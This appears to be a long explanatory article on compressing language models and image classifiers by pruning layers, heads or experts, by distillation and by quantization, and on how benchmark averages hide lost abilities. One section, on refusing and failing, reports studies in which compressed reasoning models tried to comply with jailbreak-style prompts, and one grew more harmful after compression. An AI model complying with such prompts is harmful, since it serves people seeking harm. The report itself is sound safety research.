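A transformer layer takes in a vector h from the residual stream and passes on h + f(h), where f(h) is what the layer adds. If we delete the layer, the next one receives h instead, which has the right number of entries and, if f(h) is small, nearly the right values. This change in input slightly changes what the later layers compute. Deep layers have fewer layers after them, so Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, expected them to be safer to remove than shallow ones.

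To choose which layers to remove, researchers often use a score called block influence. If h′ is the layer's output, the score is

1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

averaged over some sample text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between input and output, so a layer that barely turns the vector scores close to 0. For example, suppose the input is (10, 0). A layer that adds (0, 1) has a block influence of 0.005, and one that adds (−5, 5) has a block influence of 0.29. A pruning method called ShortGPT would remove the layer with the lower score.

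Like magnitude pruning, block influence doesn't measure how much the rest of the network depends on a small value. If the 1 in the second entry were the answer to a sum, deleting the layer would barely change the vector's direction but would remove the answer.

Gromov and colleagues used a similar measure to remove whole blocks of consecutive layers. They removed the block whose input and output vectors had the smallest angle between them, then trained the model briefly on web text so that the remaining layers worked together better. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed fairly flat until they had removed about half the layers of the Llama-2 models, 35% of Mistral 7B's, 25% of Phi-2's or 20% of the Qwen models'. Beyond that, scores dropped sharply to the level of guessing. Simply removing the deepest layers, except the last one, worked about as well after the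 same kind of brief training.

Other results in the same paper show that deep layers do contribute. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell as soon as any layers were removed. The loss on ordinary text also rose steadily as more layers were removed. Answer length doesn't seem to fully explain the lower scores, because MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store much of a model's knowledge, while deeper layers do more complicated computation.

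### How much further training restores

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much of the performance lost by removing layers could be recovered with a single 80 GB GPU. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then had each original model answer roughly 90,000 prompts and trained the pruned copy on those answers. This simple form of distillation worked much better than training on the answers that came with the prompts. For Llama, it raised the pruned model's generative performance from 32% to 63% of the original's.

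The table shows the effect of removing layers chosen by block influence. "Score kept" is the pruned model's score divided by the original's, averaged over seven multiple-choice classification benchmarks or four generative benchmarks covering maths, programming and summarising. The GSM8K columns come from a separate experiment, described below.

| Model | Classification score kept | Generative score kept | GSM8K after training on GSM8K | GSM8K, unpruned |
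|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 82.1% | 42.1% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | – | – |

With a different set of prompts, Llama kept slightly more of its classification performance, 91.4%, and slightly less of its generative performance, 61.9%.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the pruned Llama retained its classification performance. Random guessing would earn about half of the original Llama's classification score, but almost none of its score for maths or programming. Counting only the score above chance, the pruned Llama kept roughly 84% on classification. That is still well above 63%, so guessing explains only some of the gap.

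Shrestha and colleagues tested whether more maths training would restore the pruned models' scores. They retrained all the remaining weights on the original models' answers to GSM8K's training problems, using eight answers per problem. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5% and Qwen's from 2.1% to 65.2%, but every model stayed well below its unpruned score.

I don't think 51.5% is the most that Llama could recover, because the same model with the same number of layers missing scored 60.1% on GSM8K after the general training on 90,000 prompts. The supposedly more favourable training did worse, possibly because it covered only about 7,500 different problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also helped some of the pruned models. It raised a Mistral model with seven missing layers to 28.5%, though the score fell sharply when training continued. Shrestha and colleagues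 don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

### Sums and brackets

A model can fail a word problem because its output is rambling, it misinterprets the question or it gets the arithmetic wrong. To test arithmetic alone, Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Every answer was a single digit, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The three models they tested averaged 29% with a quarter of their layers removed. Llama scored 60% before pruning and 50% after pruning and recovery training.

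The same problem appears in longer answers. One pruned model had to work out how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays 6 a day. It set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

Deleting layers could easily cause arithmetic errors, since Feucht and colleagues traced much of Llama's addition to a few neurons in layer 18. Shrestha and colleagues found that Llama's arithmetic worsened most when they removed layers near the middle.

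In programming, the pruned models often used undefined variables or mismatched brackets, as in `arr[n - 1 - i)`. Removing just layer 23 of Qwen made such errors much more common. The errors persisted after recovery training, and they make a program less likely to run even when the idea behind it is good. Summarising was much less sensitive to the loss of a single layer.

Shrestha and colleagues report that with only two layers removed, Llama and Qwen kept about 85–90% of their generative performance and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times faster.

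### NVIDIA's prune-then-distil method

NVIDIA's Minitron method uses far more training to repair a pruned model. It removes part of a large model and then distils the original into what remains. In the usual form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token by minimising

−Σ p_teacher(v) log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Suppose the next word in a text is "big", and the teacher gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and "large" 0.3. Ordinary training would only push the student towards "big". Distillation also teaches it that "large" would have been a reasonable choice, so it learns more from each word.

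NVIDIA made one Minitron model by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and distilling the original into the rest, using about 94 billion tokens of text. Shrestha and colleagues trained the released model further and tested it. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, or 49% and 34% of the original's scores. On the one-digit sums, accuracy fell from 58% to 13% after pruning, and the researchers report that the later training didn't restore it.

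Shrestha and colleagues treat this case as only suggestive. NVIDIA removed twice the share of layers that they did, chose the layers differently and used different training data. The released model also hadn't gone through the later stages of NVIDIA's process, which included training on maths and code, instruction tuning and training on preferences, and after which NVIDIA reported stronger results. So heavy distillation alone didn't restore the missing abilities in this model, but a full training process might restore more of them.

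### Long chains of reasoning

Many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and usually do better when they can write more. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning still helps when layers are removed. Two models, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B, were given between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning on competition maths and graduate-level science questions.

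Removing one layer from s1.1-7B substantially reduced the benefit of extra thinking. Qwen3-8B mostly kept its performance after losing one layer, although in a separate test its score on AIME, a hard maths competition, collapsed after a single removal. Removing two or three layers sharply reduced its performance, and extra thinking no longer helped much. Its MMLU score declined only gradually, so someone who checked only MMLU could easily have missed the problem.

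The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. For s1.1-7B, the share of looping answers rose from 30% to 83% after ShortGPT removed one layer. Retraining reduced this share to zero but didn't restore the model's accuracy.

In one AIME problem, the model had to find the smallest prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then the smallest n that works for that prime. The pruned model correctly found the prime, 17, but then repeated the same line over and over. After retraining, it no longer looped, but it chose the wrong prime, 11, and answered 5 instead of 110.

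Wang and colleagues retrained on at most 10,000 examples, so their results don't rule out recovery with much more data. AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences between pruned models are unreliable, but the drops after removing two or three layers are too large for the small number of problems to explain.

### Attention heads and narrower layers

Instead of removing whole layers, one can make them narrower by removing attention heads or MLP neurons. Each head in an attention layer adds its own vector to the residual stream, so removing a head removes one term from a sum. Removing an MLP neuron only requires deleting its row of incoming weights, its bias and its column of outgoing weights.

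Removing an entry from the residual stream is harder, because every layer uses the same stream. A method called SliceGPT first rotates the stream so that most of its variation falls along a few entries. For example, suppose two entries are usually almost equal, as in (5, 5.1) and (3, 2.9). Rotating these pairs by 45 degrees gives about (7.14, 0.07) and (4.17, −0.07), so we can drop the second entry with little error. But Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude showed that variation isn't the same as importance.

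Dynamic pruning keeps all the layers but skips some for each token. A small extra network, the router, outputs g = 1 to run a layer or g = 0 to skip it, and the stream becomes h + g f(h). This saves computation, but the whole model still has to be in memory.

In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: an instruction model, which answers directly, and a reasoning model, which they had trained to reason at length. They tested the instruction model on classification and generation, and the reasoning model on reasoning. The table shows the average fall in score, relative to the unpruned model, across the methods of each type.

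| Test and share removed or skipped | Removing layers | Narrowing layers | Skipping layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 20% | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Classification, 40% | 25% | 31% | 22% |
| Generation, 20% | 23% | 22% | 24% |
| Generation, 40% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| Reasoning, 20% | 44% | 50% | 80% |
| Reasoning, 40% | 85% | 78% | 83% |

No approach preserved reasoning well. Removing layers was slightly better than narrowing them at 20% pruning but worse at 40%. Ding and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than width at high levels of pruning, but for reasoning this depends on one narrowing method, SliceGPT. The unpruned model averaged 35.7% on the reasoning tests. At 40% pruning, SliceGPT averaged 11.3%, mainly because it still solved 29% of the problems on one maths benchmark. The other narrowing method, LLM-Pruner, averaged 4.7%, slightly less than the average for removing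 layers.

The skipping methods also differed more than the averages show. SkipGPT lost less than 5% on classification and generation when it skipped 60% of the computation. On reasoning, it lost 92% when it skipped only 20%, and its output became repetitive and incoherent. MOD, which fixes how many tokens each layer processes, lost 60% on the same tests.

Ding and colleagues also found that performance depends heavily on the text used for pruning and repair. With general web text or ordinary instruction data, scores on their harder tests fell to nearly zero. Results were much better with the original model's training data, which people who download a model often don't have.

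### Removing experts

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If g_k is the share that the router gives to expert k, the layer adds

Σ g_k f_k(h)

to the stream, where the sum covers only the chosen experts. Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. It has 384 experts per layer to choose from, picks 8 of them for each token, and uses only about 32 billion weights at a time. The rest still take up memory, so they are an obvious target for pruning. When an expert is missing, the router picks the next best one, so the amount of computation per token stays about the same.

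The simplest way to choose is to remove the experts that the router uses least. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, instead score each expert by

S_j = average of g_j(h) ‖f_j(h)‖ over the tokens for which the router picks expert j

Suppose the router picks expert A for 1,000 tokens, with a share of 0.1 and an output of size 2, and expert B for 10 tokens, with a share of 0.5 and an output of size 4. A's score is 0.2 and B's is 2. A method based on frequency would remove B, but REAP keeps it, because B may be a specialist that matters a lot for the few tokens routed to it.

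Performance depends heavily on how the experts to remove are chosen. When Lasby and colleagues removed the half of Kimi-K2's experts that were used least often, its average programming score fell from 63.1% to 5.6%. When they used REAP to choose which half to remove, the score was 62.4% without retraining.

Other researchers had proposed merging similar experts instead of deleting them. Suppose the router uses expert A, which outputs 10, for nine tokens, and expert B, which outputs 0, for one. A merged expert weighted by use would always output 9, which is off by 1 for nine tokens and by 9 for the other. If we delete B and A takes over, the output is exactly right for nine tokens and off by 10 for the other. Merging has the smaller average squared error here (9 instead of 10), so the theoretical argument for deletion isn't decisive. But Lasby and colleagues found that REAP, which deletes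 experts, usually did better than merging on tasks where the model had to write something, especially when the number of experts was halved.

The table shows scores before and after REAP removed half the experts.

| Task | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-30B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 → 61.9 | 63.1 → 62.4 | 55.8 → 54.1 | 58.0 → 51.5 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0 → 52.2 | 55.4 → 57.6 | – | – |
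| Using tools over several turns | 38.0 → 37.1 | 35.5 → 16.4 | – | – |
| Mathematics | – | – | 88.7 → 85.7 | 88.2 → 85.7 |
| Creative writing | – | – | 81.1 → 71.8 | 83.9 → 75.4 |
| Multiple choice | 75.0 → 69.2 | 78.0 → 64.3 | 72.1 → 50.3 | 74.7 → 55.4 |

Removing half the experts from the two largest models barely reduced their programming performance. It clearly reduced their performance on multiple-choice questions and creative writing, as well as Kimi-K2's performance when using tools over several turns.

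Removing layers tends to harm maths and code but spare multiple-choice scores, whereas removing experts tends to do the opposite. One possible reason is that a model with fewer experts still has all its layers, so it can carry out as many steps of computation as the original. But it may have lost knowledge that was spread across the missing experts, which would lower its scores on multiple-choice exams because they test knowledge of many subjects.

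The results also depend on the text that Lasby and colleagues used to score the experts. For the two smaller models, they used programming data before testing code, maths data before testing maths, and stories before testing creative writing. The figures in those columns therefore come from differently pruned copies, and a single copy may not do this well at everything. When they used general web text instead, programming scores collapsed, in some cases to 0%. Most of the researchers work at Cerebras, a company that sells AI hardware, so independent tests would be especially useful.

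One such test, *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), tried REAP on multilingual tasks from commercial products. It also found that deleting experts usually worked better than merging them. Qwen3-30B lost almost nothing on tasks that didn't require it to write text when a quarter of its experts were removed. Removing half lowered its scores by 22 points on writing domain descriptions and 25 on email templates. Most of the damage came from failures that average benchmark scores don't show, such as invalid formatting, untranslated phrases and text that didn't stop. The paper recommends removing no more than a quarter of the experts from a model that has to write text for customers.

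## What does a compressed network lose while its benchmark scores hold?

A benchmark score is an average, so a compressed network can get much worse on a few kinds of input while its score barely moves. If a classifier's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points on 50 of its 1,000 classes and stays the same on the others, its overall accuracy falls by only 1 point. Researchers first documented this uneven damage in image classifiers. In language models, pruning tends to harm long calculations and factual recall more than it harms multiple-choice scores.

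### Uneven damage in image classifiers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues studied networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each of several levels of sparsity, and also quantized the unpruned networks. For each class, they tested whether compression had changed accuracy by more or less than it changed overall accuracy.

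| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 76.5% | 119 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |

With a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the 58 classes for 16-bit weights are weak evidence of harm, but chance can't explain 372. Some classes gained relative to the average, though the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

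Hooker and colleagues also looked for images for which the pruned networks' most common label differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% sparsity, about 10% of the test images fit this description. Such images were already hard for an unpruned network, which labeled only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images.

To find out what was unusual about these images, 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 affected and unaffected ones. They judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. But they also judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, and that 59% showed several objects. Some of the changes therefore replaced one defensible answer with another, so the number of changed labels overstates how much ability the networks lost.

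### A wider set of tests for language models

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They removed half the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT, and quantized the models with three methods. For distillation, they tested models that other researchers had already released, including two Minitron models about half the size of Llama. They summarised each ability as

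S = (100/N) × Σ (compressed model's score / original's score)

where the sum runs over the N tests of that ability. A score of 100 means that the compressed model does as well as the original on average. The results for Llama were:

| Method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
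| Minitron, fewer layers | 92.3 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |

Quantization did the least damage. It kept more than 97% of performance on the knowledge tests, but Llama still lost 12–19% of its reasoning performance. Storing the weights in 4 bits also shrank the model from 15.0 GB to 5.4 GB. The pruned models still took up 15.0 GB, presumably because the software stored the zeroed weights like any others.

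Qwen was more robust than Llama. With Wanda, it kept 90% of its performance on knowledge and 79% on reasoning, a much smaller gap than Llama's. The losses in one model are therefore a poor guide to the losses in another.

The ratios for Llama also understate how much knowledge it lost. Wanda reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 61.4% to 40.6%, which gives a ratio of 66%. But each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Llama's margin above guessing fell from 36.4 points to 15.6, or 43% of the original. Other tests in the knowledge score held up better, including HellaSwag, though HellaSwag mostly tests common sense.

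Guessing also raised the reasoning score. One of the three reasoning tests, GPQA-Diamond, is multiple choice. The pruned Llama's score on it fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, about what guessing would earn, yet this counted as keeping 70% of the original score. On the other two tests, which required working out answers to maths problems, the model kept only 25%. Pruning did harm reasoning more than knowledge, but after allowing for guessing, the model kept 43% of its knowledge score and 25% of its reasoning score, a smaller gap than the original 84% and 40%.

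### Recognising a fact and recalling it

An earlier study, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), seems to have found nearly the opposite. Cutting a language model's size by more than 30%, either by pruning it or by training a smaller one from the start, significantly reduced its ability to recall facts from its training. Yet models cut by 60–70% kept most of their ability to use information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a long text or learning a function from examples.

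The two studies conflict partly because one tested whether a model can use its prompt and the other tested whether it can reason in many steps. A model that can find a number in a long document may still be unable to do five calculations with it, so their results don't conflict about reasoning.

They may not disagree about facts either, because all the knowledge tests in UniComp are multiple choice. Suppose a model ranks "Canberra" first as the capital of Australia before pruning, but ranks "Sydney" slightly higher afterward. If asked for the capital, it will now answer "Sydney". But if the options are Canberra, Lima, Oslo and Cairo, it will still answer correctly, because it only has to rank Canberra above the other three. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a good deal of forgetting.

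Later evidence supports this explanation. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, removed half the weights of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, and gave it several kinds of test. These are its scores in English after pruning with Wanda, with the share of the original score that remained after subtracting what guessing would earn:

| Test | Original | Pruned | Share kept above guessing |
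|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice about a passage in the prompt (Belebele) | 86.4 | 77.6 | 86% |
| Multiple choice from memory (MMLU) | 55.2 | 48.3 | 77% |
| Open questions from memory (MKQA) | 32.1 | 17.0 | 53% |

The model kept most of its ability to use a passage, less of its ability to recognise facts, and about half of its ability to recall them. We would expect this order if both earlier studies were right. Llama 3 8B also kept 53% of its score on the open questions (20.4, down from 38.6).

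The comparison is imperfect because the tests cover different facts, and the open questions may be harder. MKQA also scores answers by how many words they share with the expected answer, so a pruned model could lose points by wording a correct answer differently. A better experiment would test the same facts with and without answer options. For now, the UniComp results support the claim that pruned models can still recognise many facts, but not the stronger claim by von Rad and colleagues that factual recall largely survives.

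### Most cells right, no maze solved

When a task requires a long, exact answer, scoring the whole answer can reveal damage that scoring each part hides. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (Kolawole, Jim and colleagues, 2026) studies small puzzle-solving networks, with about 5 to 7 million weights, that improve an answer by applying the same block of weights repeatedly. A network solves a 30-by-30 maze only if it labels all 900 cells correctly. The table shows the results of removing a quarter of the structure by magnitude, without retraining.

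| Puzzle | Cells right before | Cells right after | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 99.5% | 86.4% | 86.8% | 0% |
| Sudoku | 87.5% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 0% |
| ARC (abstract patterns in grids) | 87.6% | 0.3% | 36.0% | 0% |

At 86.4% accuracy, about 122 of the 900 cells in each maze are wrong on average, so it isn't surprising that no maze was completely right. If errors were independent, the chance of labelling all 900 cells correctly would be 0.864⁹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁵⁷.

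However, the same calculation is wrong for the original network, which got 99.5% of cells right. It predicts that 0.995⁹⁰⁰, or about 1%, of mazes would be perfect, but the network solved 86.8%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few mazes. It averaged 4.5 wrong cells per maze, and if all of them were in the 13.2% it failed to solve, those mazes averaged about 34 wrong cells.

The 86.4% score may also overstate the pruned network's ability. If the route takes up about an eighth of the cells, a network could score 87.5% by copying the maze without drawing a route. A much smaller network that the researchers trained by distillation got 87.3% of cells right and also solved no mazes. So the pruned network may have lost all ability to find routes and kept only the easy part of the task, copying the maze.

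An earlier paper on the same puzzle solvers, *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (Jim, Kolawole and colleagues, 2026), concluded that pruning preserves local predictions and destroys global reasoning. That describes the maze results reasonably well, but the pruned Sudoku solver lost much of its local accuracy and the ARC solver lost nearly all of it. The paper suggests that such small networks have too little redundancy to survive pruning, in which case large language models should do better. Even a simple form of 4-bit quantization barely affected the maze solver, reducing the share of mazes it solved from 87.0% to 86.2%.

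### How errors add up over many steps

When a language model solves a problem in writing, each step usually depends on earlier ones. If each of n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that all n are right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
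| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.003% |

A fall in per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99% would be hard to notice on a one-step benchmark, but over 200 steps it reduces the success rate from 82% to 13%. The table is only a rough guide, because the maze results show that the assumption that steps fail independently can be badly wrong, and a model that checks its work can recover from some mistakes.

Compounding doesn't explain the whole loss, because pruning can also make individual steps much worse. Pruning with Wanda reduced Llama's score on the GSM8K word problems from 76.8% to 19.5%. If these problems took five steps each, accuracy per step would have fallen from about 95% to 72%. 4-bit quantization with GPTQ reduced the score only to 71.6%, which by the same calculation would be a fall from 94.9% to 93.5% per step. A change that small could easily go unnoticed on shorter tasks.

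*Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way a compressed model's individual steps could get worse. The paper studies Low-Rank Clone, an efficient distillation method that narrows the residual stream and trains only the small tables that convert between the old and new widths. In UniComp, a model made this way from Qwen kept 92% of Qwen's score on knowledge, but scored only 15.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with Qwen's 75.6%. A smaller Low-Rank Clone model tested in the paper scored 9% on GSM8K.

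They measured how many directions a layer effectively uses for its vectors:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the variation along direction j. The effective rank is 2 when two directions each have half the variation, but only 1.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%. In most layers, the small model had a much lower effective rank than its teacher. When most of the variation lies along a few directions, different tokens get similar vectors, so the model could confuse two quantities in a problem or repeat a step.

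The researchers attributed the low rank to the random values the new tables started with. When they started the tables from the teacher's most important entries instead, the model recovered much of its reasoning ability. This supports their explanation, although the new starting point also preserves more of the teacher's information in other ways. The result also shows that a model of this size needn't lose so much of that ability.

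Errors don't always grow when a network repeats the same computation. Kolawole and colleagues tested what happens when a looped network runs for longer with rounded weights. As a simple illustration, suppose each loop multiplies the existing error e by L and then adds a new rounding error δ:

new e = L × e + δ

If L is 0.5 and δ is 1, the error goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never exceeds 2. In general, the error approaches δ/(1 − L) if L is between 0 and 1, and grows by δ on every loop if L is 1. The networks studied mostly behaved like the first case, so extra loops rarely widened the gap between the compressed network and the original. The exceptions were mainly networks whose loops never converged to an answer.

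Even a compressed network that fails may be close to the right answer. With 3-bit weights, a looped language model called Huginn solved 3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 42% at full precision. When it switched back to the original weights for the last 16 of its 32 loops, it solved 40%. The first 16 loops evidently hadn't ruined the calculation, though the result doesn't show that the 3-bit model could have solved the problems without the original weights.

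### The text used to choose the weights

Wanda and SparseGPT use sample text, called calibration text, to choose which weights to remove. Suppose a weight of 1 has an input of size 0.1 on ordinary web pages and 5 on maths problems. Its Wanda score is 0.1 when the calibration text is web pages and 5 when it is maths problems, so an engineer who calibrates only on web pages would probably remove that weight.

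The choice of calibration text accounts for part of the damage to reasoning. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with maths problems and science questions, the pruned Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, still well below the original's 76.8%, and its knowledge scores held. The new calibration text included problems from GSM8K, so the gain on other kinds of maths might be smaller. The same change did not significantly help quantized models.

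Kurz and colleagues tested seven languages and found that calibrating on the language a model's users speak reliably improved perplexity but often didn't improve anything else. When they pruned Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT, its perplexity on Arabic text was 19.1 after calibration on Arabic and 36.2 after calibration on Spanish. But on questions about Arabic passages, the version calibrated on Arabic scored 36.3% and the one calibrated on Spanish 38.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Both did better than the version calibrated on English, which scored 26.4%, barely more than guessing.

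The researchers suggest that compressing a model using text in the target language preserves what it needs to write that language fluently, but not the knowledge and reasoning it shares across languages. Mixing several languages sometimes helped, but they couldn't find a rule for choosing the mixture.

The evidence is less clear for von Rad and colleagues' conclusion that compression harms other languages more than English. Half of their multilingual and cultural score comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. On the exam questions alone, Llama pruned with Wanda kept 73% of its score across 14 languages and 66% on the English exam. The Minitron models do fit the conclusion, keeping about 76% across the 14 languages and at least 94% in English.

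### Refusing a request and failing at it

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and compression can change this behaviour even when performance holds up. In UniComp, for example, compressing Llama with GPTQ preserved almost all of its knowledge score but only 84% of its safety score. Across the study's 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between how much performance and how much safety a model kept was −0.04. The correlations for fairness and privacy were 0.36 and 0.33, which weren't significant either. With only 17 cases, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

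A compressed model's safety score can also improve because the model has become less able to carry out harmful requests. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on prompts designed to get around their safety training. Compression often made the answers less harmful, but rarely by making the models refuse more often. More commonly, they tried to comply and produced something that didn't work. One of the three models, however, generally gave more harmful answers after quantization or pruning. Of the compression methods tested, quantization changed safety and reasoning the least on average.

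This difference matters if somebody later improves the compressed model. Recovery training that restored its reasoning could also make its harmful answers work again, whereas a model that had learned to refuse might keep refusing.

### Testing a compressed model

Someone who claims that a compressed model still performs as well as the original should run both on the same inputs and report:

- how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right
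- scores for each language, class or type of question, with the score for guessing next to every multiple-choice result
- answers to the same factual questions with and without options
- results on tasks with long answers, where one mistake can spoil the whole answer
- refusals and failed attempts at harmful requests as separate figures

The tests, or at least some of them, should come from a different source than the calibration text. The comparison should also include an ordinary dense model of about the same size in memory.

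Each group needs enough examples to measure its accuracy reliably. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a network that is right 80% of the time on a class could easily score 74% or 86% by chance. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,500 examples. Detecting a difference between two models may take fewer if both are tested on the same examples and agree on most of them.

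## Why can large networks be made smaller at all?

Pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights of some image classifiers without lowering their accuracy. But a sparse network trained from new random weights often does worse than a pruned network of the same size. So the extra weights may help during training even when the finished network doesn't need them.

### The lottery ticket experiment

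Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network contains a small one that happened to start with good weights. They looked for it as follows:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved starting values.
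5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

This leaves 0.8ⁿ of the weights after n rounds, or about 11% after ten rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Let θ₀ be the list of starting weights and m a mask with a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each removed one. The small network starts from m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Frankle and Carbin call this network a winning ticket if it matches the dense network's accuracy in at most as many training steps.

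"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" found winning tickets in a network with 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the dense network, and one with only 3.6% still matched the dense network's accuracy. With the same connections but new starting weights, accuracy began to fall once about 21% of the weights were left. The pattern of connections alone therefore couldn't explain the tickets' success.

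Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that training a dense network mainly trains a subnetwork with good starting weights. If so, a larger network would be easier to train because it contains more candidate subnetworks.

### Rewinding to just after the start

The method failed on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tried it on ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The small network classified 73.7% of images correctly, 2.4 points below the dense network and barely better than a network with the same mask and new random weights (73.4%).

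The method worked when it reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of from the start. For ResNet-50, it had to use the values from about 5% of the way through training.

To find out why, they trained two copies of the same small network on the same data in different random orders. They then tested the networks with weights

αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the final weights of the two copies and α runs from 0 to 1. If the error stays low all the way, both copies have ended up in the same valley of the loss. At high sparsity, the small networks matched the dense one only when they passed this test, and the larger networks passed it only after some training. The direction of training apparently has to settle before pruning can preserve it, though the experiment doesn't show why.

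Tickets also matter only within a certain range of sparsity. For two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the ranges were:

| Network | Weights left when random pruning works | Weights left when only tickets work | Weights left when neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Over 80% | 13.4–80% | Under 13.4% |
| VGG-16 | Over 16.8% | 1.2–16.8% | Under 1.2% |

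### Training the small network from new weights

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the lottery ticket hypothesis. They pruned image classifiers, discarded the surviving weights, and trained the same small architecture from new random weights. They allowed the small network more passes through the data, because each pass took less computation. These are some of their ImageNet results:

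| What they removed | Original | Pruned, with inherited weights | Same architecture, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of VGG-11's channels (groups of neurons) | 70.8% | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| Whole blocks of layers from ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| 60% of ResNet-50's single weights | 76.2% | 76.1% | 74.9% |

For structured pruning, the inherited weights gave no advantage. Pruning had found a good small architecture, which an engineer could then train from new weights. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) also found that new weights did as well or better after channel pruning, and *VACL* (2019) found differences of at most 0.16 points between the two approaches. But *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, which adjust the weights and the mask together, beat training from new weights. Training from new weights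 is also rarely practical for a large language model, because training even a smaller one from scratch takes far more compute than pruning an existing one.

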